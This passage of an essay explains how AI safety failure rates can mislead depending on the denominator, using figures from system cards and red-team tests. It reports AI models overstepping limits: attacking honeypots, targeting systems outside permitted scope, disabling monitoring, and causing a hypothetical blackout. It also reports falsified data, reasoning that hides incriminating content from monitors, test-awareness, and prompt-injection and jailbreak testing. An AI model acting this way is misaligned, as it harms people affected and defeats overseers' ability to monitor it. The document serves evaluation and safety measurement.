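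In the invented service, a model that never refused anything would get the same score. It would give catastrophic help 1,000 times in a billion queries, which is one failure per million. In general, if a share d of queries ask for catastrophic help and the model never fails on any others, a model that never refuses scores 1 − d. The developer can use this to convert the headline figure into the share of catastrophic requests that the model refuses:

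share refused = 1 − (1 − score) ÷ d

With d at one in a million, a score of 99.9999% means that the model refuses none of the catastrophic requests. If d were one in 100,000, the same score would mean that it refused 90% of them. Without d, readers can't tell whether the score describes a fairly careful model or one with no safeguards.

The same comparison works for agents. If the maintenance agent caused a blackout in all 20 episodes where it could, it would still behave safely in 99.8% of its episodes and 99.999% of its actions.

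A large test on ordinary traffic reveals little about how a model handles catastrophic requests. Three million random queries without a failure would support the 99.9999% claim with 95% confidence, but only about three of them would be catastrophic requests. At the same confidence level, the failure rate for such requests could still be as high as 63%.

The table compares what happens when someone makes a real request to each of four models that all behave safely in at least 99.9999% of queries. It uses the invented service's 100 attackers, with ten attempts each, and assumes that failures are independent.

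| Catastrophic requests refused | Queries handled safely | Attackers helped, out of 100 | Chance of any failure in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9999% | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 99.99995% | 99.9 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 99.999999% | 9.6 | 99.996% |
| 99.999% | 99.999999999% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The second column hardly seems to change, while the share of attackers helped falls from all to almost none. A model that refuses half of the requests halves the number of failures per query but stops almost no one who tries ten times.

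The attackers column depends heavily on how many times each attacker tries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The lower measured rates suggest that some targets were much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 is an older model, so the measured rates don't describe current ones.

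The last column requires a horizon, which the announcement also omits. A failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures in a year with a billion queries, but only about a 1% chance of any failure in a pilot with 10,000 queries. A reader can't tell which of these situations the developer is describing.

### What inflates a denominator

A developer can end up with a flattering denominator without meaning to mislead anyone, because logs already count queries and actions, while identifying attackers or opportunities takes extra work. Whatever the motive, four practices account for much of the problem.

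**Counting trivial opportunities.** The maintenance agent had 20 real opportunities to cause a blackout and took one, so it resisted 95% of them. If the company counted every episode in which the agent could run a command as an opportunity, it could report that the agent resisted 99.99% of 10,000. Most of those commands could not have reached the power grid.

OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents, are a real case where the choice matters. The testers looked for *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in outside material take control of an agent. They ran the agent 100 times and sent it 500 simulated emails in each run, 166 of them attacks. No attack succeeded. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each possible denominator.

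| Denominator | Number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 3% |
| Attack emails | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| All emails | 50,000 | 0.006% |

The harmless emails don't test resistance to attacks, so the last bound is meaningless. The middle bound would be valid if the attacks were independent, but the emails in a run share a context, and one attacker model wrote them all. OpenAI gives all three counts and states its result for the 100 runs, which is the most cautious choice.

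**Splitting episodes into turns.** If one answer in a 20-answer conversation is dangerous, the conversation is unsafe even though 95% of its answers are safe. OpenAI scores its simulated conversations about mental health by the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. That is reasonable for measuring the general quality of a long conversation. For a catastrophic request, one bad message may be all the attacker needs, so the developer should score any conversation that contains one as a failure.

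Averaging catastrophic and minor harms together can hide a large rise in the catastrophic ones. Suppose the invented service gives 100,000 rude or careless answers a year as well as its ten catastrophic ones. If the catastrophic failures rose tenfold, the total would go up by less than 0.1%, too little for anyone watching the combined rate to notice.

Combined rates can also hide changes in opposite directions among less serious harms. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask for confirmation. With the policy, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. The rise may be chance, but a company worried mainly about leaks would learn nothing useful from the overall improvement.

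A claim that gives a low rate per answer can hide many failures if it leaves out the horizon, the number of answers it covers. Before GPT-5.4's results were known, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. That threshold was sensible given what their method could detect. But a behaviour just below it could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion answers, so for a catastrophic act the hypothesis would give no reassurance even if it were true.

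### Reading hard cases as ordinary use

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failure rate on selected hard cases as the rate in ordinary use. The model failed on 20% of the invented developer's 500 hard prompts. Someone who applied that rate to the year's 1,000 catastrophic requests would expect 200 failures instead of ten, or 200 million if they applied it to all traffic.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the gap can be for an agent. The testers gave the model some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a *honeypot*, a tempting target outside the permitted task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. In a simulation of ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 0.135% of tasks, about 1/400 of the honeypot rate.

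These rates measure different acts, so their ratio can't be used to convert one into the other. A headline saying that Sol "attacks forbidden systems more than half the time" would be wrong, because OpenAI chose problems that were extremely difficult or impossible and switched off its cyber safeguards. The 55.4% is still worrying for anyone who plans to give the model similar problems, since it shows what the model may do when legitimate methods keep failing.

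GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a perfect score on hard cases, just as they can from a poor one.

### Figures from current system cards

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra contains several results for biological misuse. The table shows the share of answers that failed in each of four tests. The unit in every test is one answer to one request.

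| Requests | Safeguards outside the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, severe harm | Off | 89.7% | 1.8% | 50-fold |
| OpenAI's refusal test, severe harm | Off | 5.7% | 0.2% | about 28-fold |
| OpenAI's refusal test, dual use | Off | 8.9% | 3.0% | 3-fold |
| Requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse | On | 33.8% | 17.1% | 2-fold |

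Astra did better than Sol in every test, which is strong evidence that it refuses more. The size of the difference depends on who chose the requests. Attacker models wrote the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which explains Sol's very poor result. OpenAI says that the result does not represent real traffic. Astra's 1.8% failure rate comes from attacks written for its predecessors, but someone attacking Astra would develop new prompts for it. To check whether the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training.

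OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. The pass rate is close to a per-attacker rate, and OpenAI plots it against the budget, which shows the effect of persistence. But the attackers are automated ones that OpenAI chose, and the test leaves out the filters that protect the public service.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, which makes its result more relevant to the public product. But the 17.1% is not the probability of getting useful help with a weapon. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that non-refusals can differ greatly in risk. None of the four rates gives the number of failures per year.

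The simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work uses a different unit, the agent's final turn in a task that an employee had previously given to an agent. Out of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the absence of highest-level flags would support an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 tasks on the rate of such actions.

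But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. So some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI presents the simulation as evidence about risk inside the company and says that it does not directly measure safety for outside users. The simulation also does not give a rate per opportunity, because many of the tasks may have offered no chance to do serious damage.

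Two results from outside testers in the same card show how much a rate can depend on one scenario. In AISI's simulated cyber challenges, Astra went after targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. Which rate is closer to a particular customer's risk depends on how clearly that customer writes its instructions. AISI's later report gives 29.2% for completed attacks, so comparing these figures requires checking the scenarios and model version behind each.

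Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. All these runs repeated a single simulated research task, so they measure Astra's behaviour in that task quite precisely but count as only one trial for a claim about new tasks. Apollo doesn't regard low rates in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

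Anthropic's September card states that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. The unit is a malicious request, and testers wrote the inputs. This is useful evidence that the new model is not much more willing than recent models to obey such requests. It does not cover harm that an agent does while working on a legitimate task, and readers must look up the earlier rates to estimate the absolute level.

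Anthropic's older *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, states its unit clearly, defining a single-turn test as one response to one user query. On requests that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, 98.76% of Claude Opus 4.1's responses were harmless, with a margin of 0.29 percentage points. The tests were only in English. They covered a wide range of banned topics, so the remaining 1.24% is not a failure rate for catastrophic requests. The overall figure also combines two modes, with failure rates of 1.55% for standard thinking and 0.94% for extended thinking. A customer who uses only one mode should quote the rate for that mode.

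### One number or several

A single headline number is defensible for one specific question, provided the completed form is available with it. An engineer comparing two versions of a model on the same test needs only the two failure rates and their uncertainty. One number can also be enough for a bounded service such as Zhao's customer-support model, because it has a known group of users, one kind of task and one rule for failure.

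An upper bound on deployment risk is the most useful single number for deciding whether to deploy a system at all. A claim such as "The chance that this agent causes a blackout this year is below 1%" already accounts for the number of episodes and opportunities, so a manager can compare it directly with the risk the company is willing to accept. The bound's reliability depends on the entries used to calculate it.

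When attackers choose the inputs, or when readers expect different traffic from the developer's, the developer should publish the failure rate per real request or opportunity, how often these requests or opportunities arise, the success rate per attacker for several budgets, and the expected number of failures over the horizon. If it reports any rate over all traffic, it should put the score of a model that never refuses next to it.

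If a company publishes several numbers, its marketing department may quote only the best one. Publishing a single number doesn't remove that risk, because the company can still pick the best one before publication, when nobody outside can see the alternatives. Publishing the same set of numbers for every model would make selective quotation easier to spot.

For the invented service, the developer could replace "99.9999% safe" with something like this: "Last year, people asked the model for catastrophic help about 1,000 times, and it gave that help about ten times. About one attacker in ten succeeded within ten attempts. We expect a similar number next year unless attackers find a better method."
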